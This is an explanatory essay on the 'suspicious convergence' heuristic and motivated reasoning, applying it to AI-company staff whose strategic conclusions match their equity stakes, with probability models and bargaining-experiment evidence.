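# Suspicious convergence: when an actor's strategic conclusions match its self-interest

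## What the heuristic says and where it came from

Suspicious convergence occurs when what someone concludes is best matches what already served their interests so closely that it suggests bias. Gregory Lewis warned about it in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), addressing fellow members of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. More recently, people have applied the same warning to AI companies. Some people who build advanced AI believe that it could kill everyone, have concluded that they should build it anyway, and have become rich by doing so.

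Lewis opens with an imaginary conversation in which Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver then claims that donating to the opera is best for human welfare too.

Lewis makes two objections to that reply, which are easy to confuse. He calls the match *surprising* because what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another. This point is about probability, and would hold even if someone with no interest in music had reported the result. He also calls the match *suspicious* because bias explains it better than the merits of opera do. Oliver loves opera and probably looked for reasons in its favour.

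Either charge can hold without the other. Suppose Eleanor, who has never sat through an opera, compares several hundred charities on welfare alone and finds the opera house at the top. She should be surprised and check her figures, but her own tastes don't explain the result. Or suppose a friend asks Oliver for a good evening out and he recommends the opera. He plainly chose it because he loves opera, but he has claimed no coincidence that needs explaining. Lewis's complaint needs both charges. He uses some statistics on how seldom one option tops two different scales to argue that the opera is unlikely to be best for both the arts and welfare. Motivated reasoning, which steers people towards a conclusion they want, usually without their awareness, is also fairly likely in a man with Oliver's commitments.

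Under the heuristic, someone's conclusion that an option best serves their professed goal deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary conclusion if the option already served them in some other way and the match would be improbable without bias.

Suspicious convergence is a reason to re-examine a conclusion, but it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Oliver could be biased and right, and Lewis notes that rejecting his claim just because of where it came from would be the genetic fallacy. A reader of the copy on LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers, wrote "Suspicious <> Wrong", using a programming symbol for "not equal to". Lewis thinks Eleanor should partly discount what Oliver tells her but should usually keep talking to him. She may have misjudged him, and even if he is biased, he may know something useful about opera or welfare. People who dismiss whatever a biased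 speaker tells them also tend to entrench their own beliefs, since they judge who is biased partly by who disagrees with them.

The heuristic applies most strongly to claims that something is *best*. Lewis gives the example of an advocate who holds that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Lewis thinks it much more likely that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, somewhat worse on taste, and clearly superior overall. One reader objected that "vegan diets" are a large class, which could easily contain the best diet on each count. Lewis partly conceded this, but still found it odd that a minority of all possible diets should keep coming out on top as the list of standards grew.

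### Lewis's examples and his sign of trouble

Few effective altruists defend the opera, and Lewis was mainly concerned with reasoning that is common among them. He observed that people who chose a career before they met effective altruism often keep it afterwards, then give reasons why staying does the most good, at least in their case. Even allowing for personal fit and the cost of retraining, he thought this happened too often.

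His other main examples concern which causes to support. Many effective altruists accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, because so many people may live in it. One would expect that belief to change where they give. Yet some who had supported global poverty charities concluded that those charities were still the best choice, now for the sake of the far future, and some supporters of animal welfare charities concluded the same about theirs. Enthusiasts for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) concluded that it was a leading way to help the world as well as a way to extend their own lives.

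In each case, a new premise ought to disturb the old choice, but the person keeps that choice and finds new reasons for it. Lewis offers this as the sign to watch for in oneself. A person who has truly changed their mind about something large should find that nearby beliefs change too, and should worry if only their justifications have changed.

Lewis also describes how these justifications tend to run. The defender of animal charities first argues that they may improve the far future by spreading concern for animals and making society more compassionate. The defender then says it is very hard to know how to help the far future directly, and Lewis thinks the argument ends there too soon. The effect of today's animal charities on the distant future is also speculative, and the defender has not shown that it is any less speculative than direct work. Nor has the defender compared animal welfare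 with other indirect routes to a good future. Lewis adds that if animal charities are justified by their effect on the far future, their supporters should favour the ones with the largest such effect, but they usually recommend the same ones as before.

I think this is the most useful part of the essay, because anyone can apply it without guessing at motives. A reader can check whether the author made the comparison that the conclusion needs.

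Failing the check is not conclusive either. Lewis writes that "the presence of suspicious patterns of belief doesn't make them unwarranted", and he gives examples of people who could pass. One might work on global poverty because they reject the case for the far future outright. Another might give great weight to the broad moral agreement that stopping tropical disease is good, and little to a contested argument about AI. In the comments on Lewis's essay, the head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, added an explanation he had missed. Event organisers kept asking her to defend poverty relief as the most important cause because it was her field, although she was deeply uncertain which cause was best. Listeners could mistake the position she had been asked to argue for a rationalisation. She admitted, though, that people who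 always argue one side can end up believing it more than they should.

Oliver might protest that he studied human welfare first and came to love the opera afterwards, or that people in the opera world know things outsiders don't. Lewis thinks most such protests are mistaken but that this is hard to show in a single case, so he suggests looking at groups. If people who encountered the opera before they thought about welfare endorse Oliver's claim far more often than people who encountered the two in reverse order, one group or the other is biased. If insiders have a record of anticipating where expert opinion will move, they may really have better judgment on the subject. He also considers tracking which way well-informed people move between causes, but people tend to hear about global poverty long before they hear about more obscure causes, so most who switch will move from global poverty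 to those causes whatever the merits.

Lewis admitted to having made the same sort of argument about global poverty. He also wrote that "my decision to stay in medicine doesn't really track the merits either", though he added that he might turn out to have been lucky. He had found no good examples among people who work on the far future, which he put down to his own bias or a selection effect. Readers have since offered some, such as the claim that building enormous language models is good for AI capabilities and also the best thing for AI safety.

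The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates Lewis's essay to 24 January 2016, five years before the founding of Anthropic, the AI company that now attracts much of the suspicion. At least one online bibliography gives the date as 16 August 2023, apparently from a later repost, which wrongly makes the essay look like a response to the AI boom.

### From rival causes to personal gain

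In most of Lewis's examples, the two matching things are public goods of some kind, such as the welfare of animals and the welfare of future people. The bias comes from attachment to a cause, as with Oliver, who isn't paid to like opera. But Lewis also listed vested interests, personal relationships and group loyalty among the things that bias people's convictions, and his career example involves a private benefit, since staying in a job avoids the cost and unpleasantness of changing it. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, later accused the movement as a whole of motivated reasoning, while conceding that such a general critique can seem to apply to almost anything.

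By May 2026 the private benefits had become large. Abraham Rowe wrote *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) when effective altruists expected a large influx of donations from Anthropic. He was leaving his job to start a charity with one narrow aim, which looked like his most useful option in every comparison that he and others had written down. Meanwhile, he was getting job offers that paid far more than he needed, and people were urging him to move to San Francisco, where he could supposedly multiply his influence over the future by between ten and a thousand. He wrote that it would be a "glorious coincidence" if the most interesting and enjoyable option, and the best for his status, were also the most useful.

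Rowe imagined taking the same jobs at his existing salary, or without the closeness to power, and found that they lost all their appeal. This showed him what had drawn him to the jobs, but not how much good he would do in them. He acknowledged this limit, noting that money and power do let people get things done, so he might be wrong to worry. One reader replied that other people might just disagree with him about what was most useful, and that debating particular projects would be better. Another, Max Görlitz, quoted the "glorious coincidence" passage and wrote that it reminded him of Lewis's essay.

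Rowe keeps Lewis's comparison but replaces "good for the arts" with "good for me". A *stake* is anything a person gains or loses depending on which conclusion they reach, whether money, power, status, identity or enjoyable work. *Merit* is how well an option serves the person's stated goal, apart from what they gain by it. Rowe's change makes the heuristic apply to far more people, since few people love opera and nearly everyone likes pay and praise. It also allows more innocent explanations, meaning causes of the match between stake and merit that involve no bias. For example, people often enjoy work because they are good at it, and may do more good in it for the same reason.

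### AI companies and what their staff own

In AI, most disputed matches with self-interest involve *strategic conclusions*, which are judgements about which course of action will best serve a large goal, such as making advanced AI go well. The boldest is the decision to build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) in order to make AI safer. A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds frontier models and gives reducing AI danger as a main reason for doing so.

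Anthropic is the clearest current example. Fortune (2026) summarised its reasoning as a theory that the company has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely, because no rival will act as responsibly. The fear behind this theory appears to be sincere. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he announced that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly confirmed that they believe this. But sincerity does not rule out suspicious convergence, because people usually do not notice when their reasoning is motivated.

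The stake is unusually easy to measure because so much of it is employee equity, which is part-ownership of the company that staff receive as pay on top of their salaries. Equity comes as shares or stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price agreed in advance. Staff normally have to stay for a set time before their equity *vests*, or becomes theirs to keep.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. Citing the company's filings, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion in other equity awards. At the closing price, an average option was worth about $94 on paper. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's holding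 at over $40 million. The wealth was widespread. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites an estimate that about 5,100 of some 5,300 employees held more than $1 million each.

This wealth is still in shares, and its owners will not keep all of it. Insiders other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, according to Mint. The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fore reports, and the company matches employees' pledges with its own shares. For people hired before 17 May 2024, it adds three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of their vested shares.

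Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any stock vests, that he had left after four, and that he therefore had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation of the company. His warning looks like a conclusion against interest, one that disadvantages the person who reaches it. However, he still owned equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

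## How often interest and merit would agree without any bias

Suppose a researcher who fears advanced AI finds that the job that would make her richest is also the most useful job she could do. How odd this is depends on how often the two would coincide for an unbiased person. Lewis offers a way to picture this, which can be used to calculate rough numbers.

### Lewis's scatterplot

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis imagines every option as a dot on a chart, with scores on one scale increasing to the right and scores on another increasing upwards. If the scales are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and the best option on one scale is no more likely than any other to be best on the second. Lewis calls this no convergence. If the scales agree perfectly, the dots fall on a straight line and the same option is best on both, which he calls strong convergence.

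Most real cases lie in between, and Lewis calls them weak convergence. For example, people who run fast can usually throw further than average, and rival moral theories mostly agree that assault and lying are bad and that kindness is good. Options plotted on two such scales form a tilted oval, so learning that an option does well on one scale should raise the estimate of how it does on the other. But the top option on one scale is still unlikely to be the top on the other.

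Lewis gives two reasons, trade-offs and chance. In the general population, people who run well tend to throw well too, but elite athletes train for one in ways that make them worse at the other, so the best runners and the best throwers are different people. Lewis thinks charities can specialise in the same way. Careers probably can too, since someone who does everything to maximise their earnings will have passed up lower-paid chances to do good.

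Even without a trade-off, chance usually makes the top scorer on one measure different from the top scorer on the other. Lewis explained this in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). He imagined a world where wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) With so few people, probably none is also exceptionally conscientious. But around 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about eleven of those should be at least two above average in conscientiousness. Adding the two scores gives each of those eleven at least five, while a typical member of the cleverest ten gets four. The richest person is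 therefore likely to be very clever, but not the cleverest. On the chart, the oval has a rounded end, so its highest and rightmost points differ.

The same option is more likely to come top on two scales when there are few options. If Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, Lewis notes, giving to the opera would come top on many scales. It is also more likely when the two scales are closely related. It isn't surprising when the best runner over 100 metres is also the best over 200, but it would be if the same athlete won the discus.

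Lewis's third condition is heavy tails, meaning that a few options score vastly higher than the rest. An option that lies far enough out on both scales has no close rivals on either. One reader of the 2014 essay simulated 1,000 options, drawing the first score from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution and adding some random noise to make the second. The option with the highest first score was then very likely to have one of the highest second scores. Lewis replied that the noise was tiny compared with the spread of the scores, so the two scales were almost identical. Heavy tails therefore make agreement more likely when one extreme quality drives both scores.

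In AI, influence might affect both personal gain and merit. A company that comes to dominate the industry makes its staff rich and gives them unusual influence over how the technology develops. But that influence is only good for the world if the company uses it well. If the company makes AI more dangerous, its size puts it at the bottom on merit, even though it is still at the top for personal gain.

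### A worked example

Each of the researcher's options can be scored for gain (how well it serves her) and for merit. We assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The correlation between them, r, is 0 if gain and merit are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly. It is negative if options with more gain tend to have less merit.

With two options, A and B, the same one wins on both scales if A leads on both or trails on both. For scores like these, the probability of that is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, a formula that appears in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay about the statistics of extreme scores. If the correlation r is 0, the probability is 1/2. If r is 0.5, arcsin(r) is π/6, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. So with only two options and a moderate correlation, interest and merit should usually agree.

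Now give her 100 options and keep r at 0.5.

1. The best of 100 bell-curve scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So the option that serves her best has a gain of about 2.5.
2. The expected merit of that option is r times its gain, or 1.25. Its actual merit also depends on things unrelated to gain, which scatter it around 1.25 with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.87.
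3. The most meritorious of the 100 options should also score about 2.5. Treat that score as a fixed bar. Her favourite is expected to fall 1.25 short, which is 1.44 times its own standard deviation of 0.87. A bell-curve score lands that far above its mean about 7% of the time.

At r = 0.9, the favourite's merit has a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so it exceeds the bar about 28% of the time.

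Using a fixed bar simplifies the calculation but underestimates the chance of a match. The best merit score varies from one set of 100 options to another, and is sometimes low enough to clear easily. The favourite's rivals also all have less gain, which usually means less merit when the correlation is high, so their best merit score tends to be lower than the fixed bar. A numerical calculation that allows for both effects gives a chance of about 11% at r = 0.5 and about 48% at r = 0.9.

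Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* agree with the higher figure. They estimate how strong the correlation must be for one option to have an even chance of winning on both scales:

| Number of options | Correlation needed for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

For any correlation short of perfect, the chance of a double winner keeps falling towards zero as options are added.

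These numbers justify less suspicion than the opera story might suggest. If gain and merit are moderately correlated, about one in nine unbiased people with 100 options each would find that the best option for them was also the best for the world, compared with one in 100 if gain and merit were unrelated. Such a match is unusual even with the correlation, but it will happen to many honest people in a large movement or industry.

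Nobody has measured the correlation between interest and merit for careers in AI, and it could be negative if, for example, the best-paid work is also the most dangerous. The number of options is also uncertain. Listing each job once for every team that is hiring could turn ten options into 100, but near-copies score similarly on both interest and merit, so they add little real competition. The relevant count includes only options that differ in substance.

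### "Good" against "best"

The same model shows why modest claims need much less defending. With 100 options and r = 0.5, the option that serves the researcher best has about a 92% chance of above-average merit and nearly an even chance of being in the top tenth, but only an 11% chance of having the most merit. A claim that her lucrative job does a lot of good would therefore be unsurprising, but a claim that it does more good than anything else she could do would need an explanation, even though both may rest on the same evidence.

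The difference between the claims matters in practice. On average, her favourite option is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in merit, while the best option is 2.5 above. If a few options do far more good than the rest, settling for a good one could mean missing most of the good she might have done.

It is also easy to argue that an option is "good". One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum deliberately constructed suspicious arguments that preventing human extinction would help to extend people's moral concern to animals and other neglected beings, and vice versa. The arguments were plausible enough to move the writer slightly in favour of both kinds of work. But the writer suspected that a little effort would produce equally good arguments for many other kinds of work, in which case such indirect benefits do little to show which option is best.

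A person who cares about both scales has a further reason to doubt that one option is best on both. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that the best all-round candidate will rarely be top on any single trait. If the researcher weighs her own comfort against the good she does, as most people do, the sensible choice will usually be strong on both scales and top on neither. She could say openly that she chose it for both reasons, which would leave no coincidence to explain.

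One of Lewis's readers compared the heuristic to the Tinbergen rule in economics, which holds that a government needs at least as many independent policies as it has targets. He applied this to his own project, which had tried both to raise money for effective causes and to do research, and decided to concentrate on one. He also argued that governments should choose the best aid projects for reducing poverty and the best climate projects for reducing emissions, without requiring each project to do both.

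Another reader suggested that someone who makes such a claim honestly should sound surprised by it. If funding the opera does maximise human welfare, its advocate should say something like "I know you wouldn't expect this". A calm tone proves little, since the surprise wears off as advocates repeat the claim. But an advocate who has never noticed that the match is odd has probably not looked very hard for other explanations.

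The researcher has to estimate merit. If she knew only how well each option served her, her favourite would also be her best guess for merit, a point Lewis makes about the opera. That guess would still probably be wrong. She can usually do better by assessing merit directly, just as a coach picking a relay team should time the runners instead of measuring their throws. Finding an option at the top of a list that someone has ranked by merit is much stronger evidence of its merit than finding it at the top of a list ranked by something else.

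### How a short list makes a match look ordinary

A common defence of building frontier models is that someone worse will build them otherwise. This simplified version of the argument compares only two options, so the one that serves the builder has a 50% chance of being better for the world even if gain and merit are unrelated. Calling the other builder "worse" also assumes in advance which option is better.

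Interest and merit are less likely to favor the same option when there are more options. Someone with the skills to found an AI company could instead do safety research elsewhere, advise a government, campaign for regulation, or help a careful competitor. With ten real options, gain and merit would need a correlation of about 0.78 for an even chance that the same option ranks first on both.

Sometimes the short list is accurate. The builder is right to leave out options that are closed or would clearly achieve nothing, but someone has to show this for each one. If the builder began with ten options and rejected eight for lack of merit, a match between interest and merit is as surprising as it would be with all ten still on the list, because any of the eight could have won.

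A short list can even make a match less likely. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* described this effect, known as Berkson's paradox. American pupils who do well in the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance test, tend to do well in the verbal part too. But if a school takes pupils with similar totals, the two scores can be negatively correlated within that school, because a pupil with a higher mathematics score must have a lower verbal one.

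People probably draw up career shortlists in much the same way, keeping jobs that score well on usefulness and pleasantness combined. Among the jobs that remain, the more pleasant ones will tend to be less useful. If the correlation between the two qualities is −0.5 among the finalists, the formula gives a one in three chance that the same job of any two wins on both. Someone choosing between two offers, one much better paid, should therefore not assume that the better-paid job is probably more useful just because pay and usefulness go together in general.

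### When benefits travel together

Some effective altruists think people rely too heavily on Lewis's argument. One critic called it highly speculative and pointed to good causes that seem to help with several problems. One of the best climate charities also seems to be among the best for air pollution. Treating children for parasitic worms seems to help their education as well as their health. Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, could spare animals and reduce emissions, provided that the energy used to make it doesn't come from fossil fuels.

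Another effective altruist replied that benefits like these tend to come together, but that the best option for one is not the best for another. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but greenhouse gas emissions only about twofold. Taking sulphur out of diesel is one of the best ways to reduce air pollution but does little for the climate. Someone who wants meat substitutes to reduce animal suffering would probably start with chicken, while someone worried about the climate would start with beef. A third participant questioned the worm example because the main reason for thinking the treatment so effective may have been its economic benefits, presumably through education, in which case the example counts one benefit twice.

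The critic accepted that the best option for one purpose is very unlikely to be the best for another, but argued that when all the direct work on a goal is highly speculative, an option with strong evidence of success at other things might be the best bet for that goal too. The critic thought direct work on the far future was this speculative. Projects with good data and quick feedback can learn from their mistakes, for instance, and healthier, richer countries may cope better with catastrophes.

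Lewis had acknowledged in a note that when something is very hard to estimate directly, a proxy can track its true value more closely than a direct estimate does. This gives the critic a fair case for some public benefits, but it gives much less support to someone who gains personally from their conclusion. Any strategy's effect on AI safety is certainly hard to estimate, but there is no comparable reason to think that a person's own wealth is a good proxy for it.

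A match becomes less surprising when someone can name a common cause. One reader of Lewis's essay recalled an argument that most of the benefits of vegan diets follow from a single fact, that animals evolved to survive and not to be eaten. Moving and thinking use energy that might otherwise have become meat, so raising animals takes more land and water and causes more emissions than growing plants. Animals also suffer when people use them for food. The reader noted that this explains why a vegan diet would be better for animals and the environment, but not why it would be tastier or healthier.

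The same test applies to AI companies. Skill at building powerful models brings in revenue and gives a company's safety researchers better models to study, so one would expect successful companies to have some advantages in safety research. But that skill is no reason to expect them to be more cautious about releasing models, or to expect their existence to slow their competitors down, so each of those claims needs a separate justification.

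### Innocent explanations and what they predict

So far, the researcher's interests have matched her conclusion by chance or because gain and merit are correlated. Interests and conclusions can also match because of how people choose work, learn about it and speak in public. These innocent explanations predict different things about who will hold a belief and whether the belief or the stake came first.

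If a stake is biasing people's judgement, their belief should usually appear or strengthen after they acquire the stake, and should weaken when they lose it. The belief should also be most common among those who gain most from it, even when they know no more than anyone else.

**Personal fit.** Talent can make a job both more enjoyable and more useful, and it comes before both the job and any belief about the job. If fit explains why people's conclusions match their interests, people with different talents should reach different conclusions about what to do themselves. A gifted engineer should think that she ought to build models and that a gifted lawyer ought to work on regulation. The two should still agree about which strategies are good for the world, since their talents have no bearing on that. Fit can therefore explain why the engineer thinks a lab is the best place for her, but not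 why she thinks the lab ought to exist. If engineers at the lab are much more likely to think it should exist than equally informed lawyers elsewhere, fit alone doesn't explain the difference.

Employers may pay more for work that matters more. People would then follow the money because it leads to useful work, and would hold the same view of a job's merit whether or not they had an offer. But pay depends on what the payer values. A charity with a safety goal might pay for safety, while investors in an AI company mainly pay for expected profits. If people follow pay only because it leads to useful work, a windfall that doesn't change the work shouldn't change their beliefs about its merit. An employee whose view of the company rose with the value of her stock options would be responding to her financial stake.

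Imagining the same job at his old salary helps Rowe separate pay from merit, but only if he also allows for the good the money could do. Someone who would give most of her pay to effective charities does more good in a better-paid job. If that is why she wants the job, it should lose its appeal if she imagines that the charities no longer need money, and keep it if she imagines having to give all the extra pay away.

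**Insiders' knowledge.** People who work on something often understand it better than outsiders, so their agreement may reflect evidence that others lack. They may well form the belief after acquiring the stake, as they would if they were biased, because they learned the evidence on the job. Lewis's tests of track record and order of exposure can help distinguish knowledge from bias, and so can the subject of the belief. An employee of an AI company may know a great deal about how its models behave and how its managers make decisions, but her job gives her no special insight into whether governments could regulate the industry or whether a competitor would be more reckless in her employer's place. If knowledge explains why insiders disagree with outsiders, they should disagree mainly on questions about the company itself, whereas bias would make them disagree wherever the answer affects the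 stake.

Another test is whether people keep the belief after they leave the company, when they have lost much of their stake but still have most of their knowledge. If the belief came from knowledge, they should largely still hold it. A change of mind is harder to interpret, because people often leave over something they have just learned, and they may want to justify leaving. Insiders at rival companies provide a further test because they have similar technical knowledge but different stakes. If their beliefs come from knowledge, they should agree about the technology, whereas bias would lead each group to think its own company the most trustworthy.

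Someone who already thinks that careful people should build frontier models is more likely to join a company that does so, so their belief comes before their stake in the company. If staff are selected this way, nearly everyone inside the company should hold the belief even if most informed people disagree, because those who disagreed never applied or turned the job down. New employees should also believe much the same on arrival as they do after a year. Whether lab staff fit that pattern or change their views once they are inside is a separate question. In either case, agreement among them is weak evidence for the belief, since the company in effect recruited for it.

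The obvious check is to look at what a person said before they had a stake, but beliefs can be hard to date. Critics of some animal advocates have complained that the advocates only began to defend their work as good for the far future after effective altruists took up that cause. A former employee of an animal charity replied that advocates had long thought about lasting change, and described an exercise in which staff imagined the world 30 years ahead. The person he was debating thought 30 years was too short to count. The two agreed on most of the facts, but not on whether advocates had held the belief before effective altruists took up the cause. If an advocate had thought only about the coming decades, then heard the case for looking much further ahead and concluded that the same work was best for that too, the convergence would still be suspicious.

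A person can also have a stake in the answer before she has a job. A student who has spent years preparing to work in AI already has something to lose if she concludes that nobody should build it, even though no company has paid her. Her early essays would show that she held her belief before she had a salary, but not that she held it before she had a stake.

People may argue for their own cause because they are asked to. The head of Giving What We Can told Lewis that organisers expected her to defend poverty relief because of her position. In such cases the speaker argues to fit the role, and their private belief may not change at all. If this explanation is right, what people say on stage should differ from what they say when someone asks for their honest estimate, and they should be able to argue for something else if the organisers ask.

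She had done so at one effective altruism conference in Oxford, where she ended up arguing for building the movement on a panel and against it in a separate talk. Even so, she disliked debates in which each speaker represents a cause, because they encourage people to cling to their positions. A commenter on Lewis's essay agreed, and wondered whether asking every speaker to try to be impartial would be a better way to find the truth than a panel of equal and opposite partisans. Company spokespeople are rarely asked to be impartial, so their public statements are a poor guide to whether they are biased. Their private estimates would be better evidence, especially any they wrote down before they had the job.

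## Evidence that people's interests bend their judgement

Personal fit, insider knowledge and selection can all make people's conclusions match their interests while their judgement stays sound. But the interest may also have changed their judgement. Nobody can rerun an AI company's history with founders who own no shares, but psychologists and economists have randomly assigned interests to people and measured what they then believed.

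### What motivated reasoning is

The standard reference on motivated reasoning is a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, *The case for motivated reasoning*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction psychologists draw between reasoning for accuracy, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, and reasoning towards a goal, where they want a particular answer. "Motivated reasoning" usually means the second. People who reason this way still weigh evidence and give reasons, and Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity". *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) also applies this phrase to AI models.

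Suppose an engineer has to judge whether her company's new model is safe to release, and her shares will rise if it is released. If she thinks the model is dangerous and says it is safe, she is lying. If she misreads a table and wrongly concludes that the model is safe, she has made an honest error, which could as easily have made the model look dangerous. If she runs four tests and shows her managers only the three that went well, she is giving them filtered evidence, meaning true information selected to lead them to a particular conclusion, though her own opinion of the model may still be accurate.

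She is using motivated reasoning if she comes to believe that the model is safe because she wants it to be. She might look hard for a flaw in the one test with a bad result, find one, and never look for the same flaw in the other three. Experiments can distinguish this from lying by rewarding people for accurate estimates, which leaves them little reason to exaggerate. They can also distinguish it from honest error by testing many people, since random mistakes roughly cancel out, leaving the shared bias.

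Developers' wishes can influence their results through the tests they choose. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers may measure a model's hacking ability on proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks, and may pick tasks that are less likely to reveal the dangerous ability. Every result would be true, but nobody would have run the more revealing tests.

She can also decide when to stop testing. Suppose the model is dangerous and each test has a 70% chance of detecting this, so a single test would wrongly clear the model 30% of the time. If she runs up to four independent tests, stops at the first pass and blames each earlier failure on the test's design, her chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, without her rigging any of the tests.

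Finally, she can demand more proof of bad news than of good. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) cites two experiments that illustrate this. In one, people were better at being sceptical of someone else's disclosures when the face-value reading was unwelcome. In the other, people made basic addition mistakes when the wrong total supported a more pleasant belief.

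### The lawsuit experiments

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff randomly assigned 98 business students to act as plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Everyone read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned money or marks for a close guess. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The outcome affected their grades.

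The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a gap of about 70% of the award. If both sides were equally biased, the role moved each student's guess by almost $11,000, even though the students had only just received it and the case had nothing to do with them.

The bias also cost the students money, so it is unlikely that they were only pretending. Nine of the 26 pairs failed to settle and paid the maximum in fees. Across the whole experiment, the average gap between the two guesses was $41,800 in pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 in pairs that settled.

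*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, 1995) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which tested when the bias enters. One group learned their roles before reading the file. The other group learned theirs after reading the file, guessing the award and judging what would be fair. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains the prediction: it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. If so, students who learned their roles first should disagree more and settle less often.

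In the original bargaining experiment, participants who learned which side they were on before reading the case materials reached an impasse more often than those who learned it afterwards. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with results largely in line with the original. An earlier review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. If this is right, a person who studies the arguments about AI before joining an AI company is better placed to judge them than one who studies them afterwards, even if both read the same things.

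Warning people about the bias didn't help. In earlier experiments, students who had heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Reading Lewis's essay on suspicious convergence may therefore not protect effective altruists from it.

A more demanding exercise worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, the other 23 pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by an average of only $4,676, and all but one pair settled. Babcock and colleagues conclude that these students showed no self-serving bias, but the standard error was about $6,100, so the true gap could plausibly have been zero or as much as $16,000. The instructions also told students that plaintiffs tend to guess too high and defendants too low. Some students may simply have adjusted their guesses to compensate, although warnings had not had that effect before.

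Other tasks produce smaller shifts. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which people heard that someone had received $25 for seven hours' work, then said what a person who worked ten hours should get. On average, they suggested $30.29 if someone else had worked the ten hours and $35.24, about 16% more, if they had worked them themselves.

The experiments show that a stake can bias a sincere judgement, and that the effect can be large, but these figures cannot be carried over to the decision to found an AI company. The students had a fixed file, a single number to guess, and a judge's ruling to check it against. A founder's question is much vaguer, which leaves more room for bias, and the founder has far more at stake. But the founder may have thought about the question for years and heard many objections, while the students had an hour or so at most with a stranger's lawsuit.

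Professional experience seems to offer limited protection against self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of the bias in experienced trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts. In the teachers' contract study, researchers asked representatives of unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable to their own. Each side uses pay in other districts to argue for what is fair. The size of the bias was related to how often talks broke down. But Autor points out that the representatives might have answered strategically, and that some third factor might explain the pattern, since they were not randomly assigned to sides.

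Even professionals need feedback to learn that they are biased. A lawyer would have to keep going to trial and getting worse rulings than expected, and Babcock and colleagues think many lawyers would still blame the judges. Someone who decides once whether to build frontier models has even less chance to learn, because they never see what would have happened if they had decided otherwise.

### When honest disagreement looks like bias

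Critics of this research argue that much apparent motivated reasoning is just people with different prior beliefs responding sensibly to the same evidence. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) states this objection mathematically, using a natural model of people who care both about accuracy and about reaching a preferred conclusion. For each such person, there is a hypothetical unbiased person with different prior beliefs who would reach exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence.

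Under Bayes' rule, people should multiply their prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose two employees read a report that is twice as likely to appear if their company is careful as if it is careless. The first started at 4 to 1 in favour of "careful", so she moves to 8 to 1. The second started at even odds and should move to 2 to 1, but wishful thinking multiplies her odds by a further four, so she also arrives at 8 to 1. If wishful thinking always leaves her odds at four times what they should be, the two women's odds will match after any series of reports and won't show which of them is biased.

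The same problem affects arguments about AI companies. If employees find a reassuring report convincing and outside critics dismiss it, the difference doesn't show that either group is biased. Whether people have good reason to trust a company should affect how readily they believe good news about it and how much they suspect the source.

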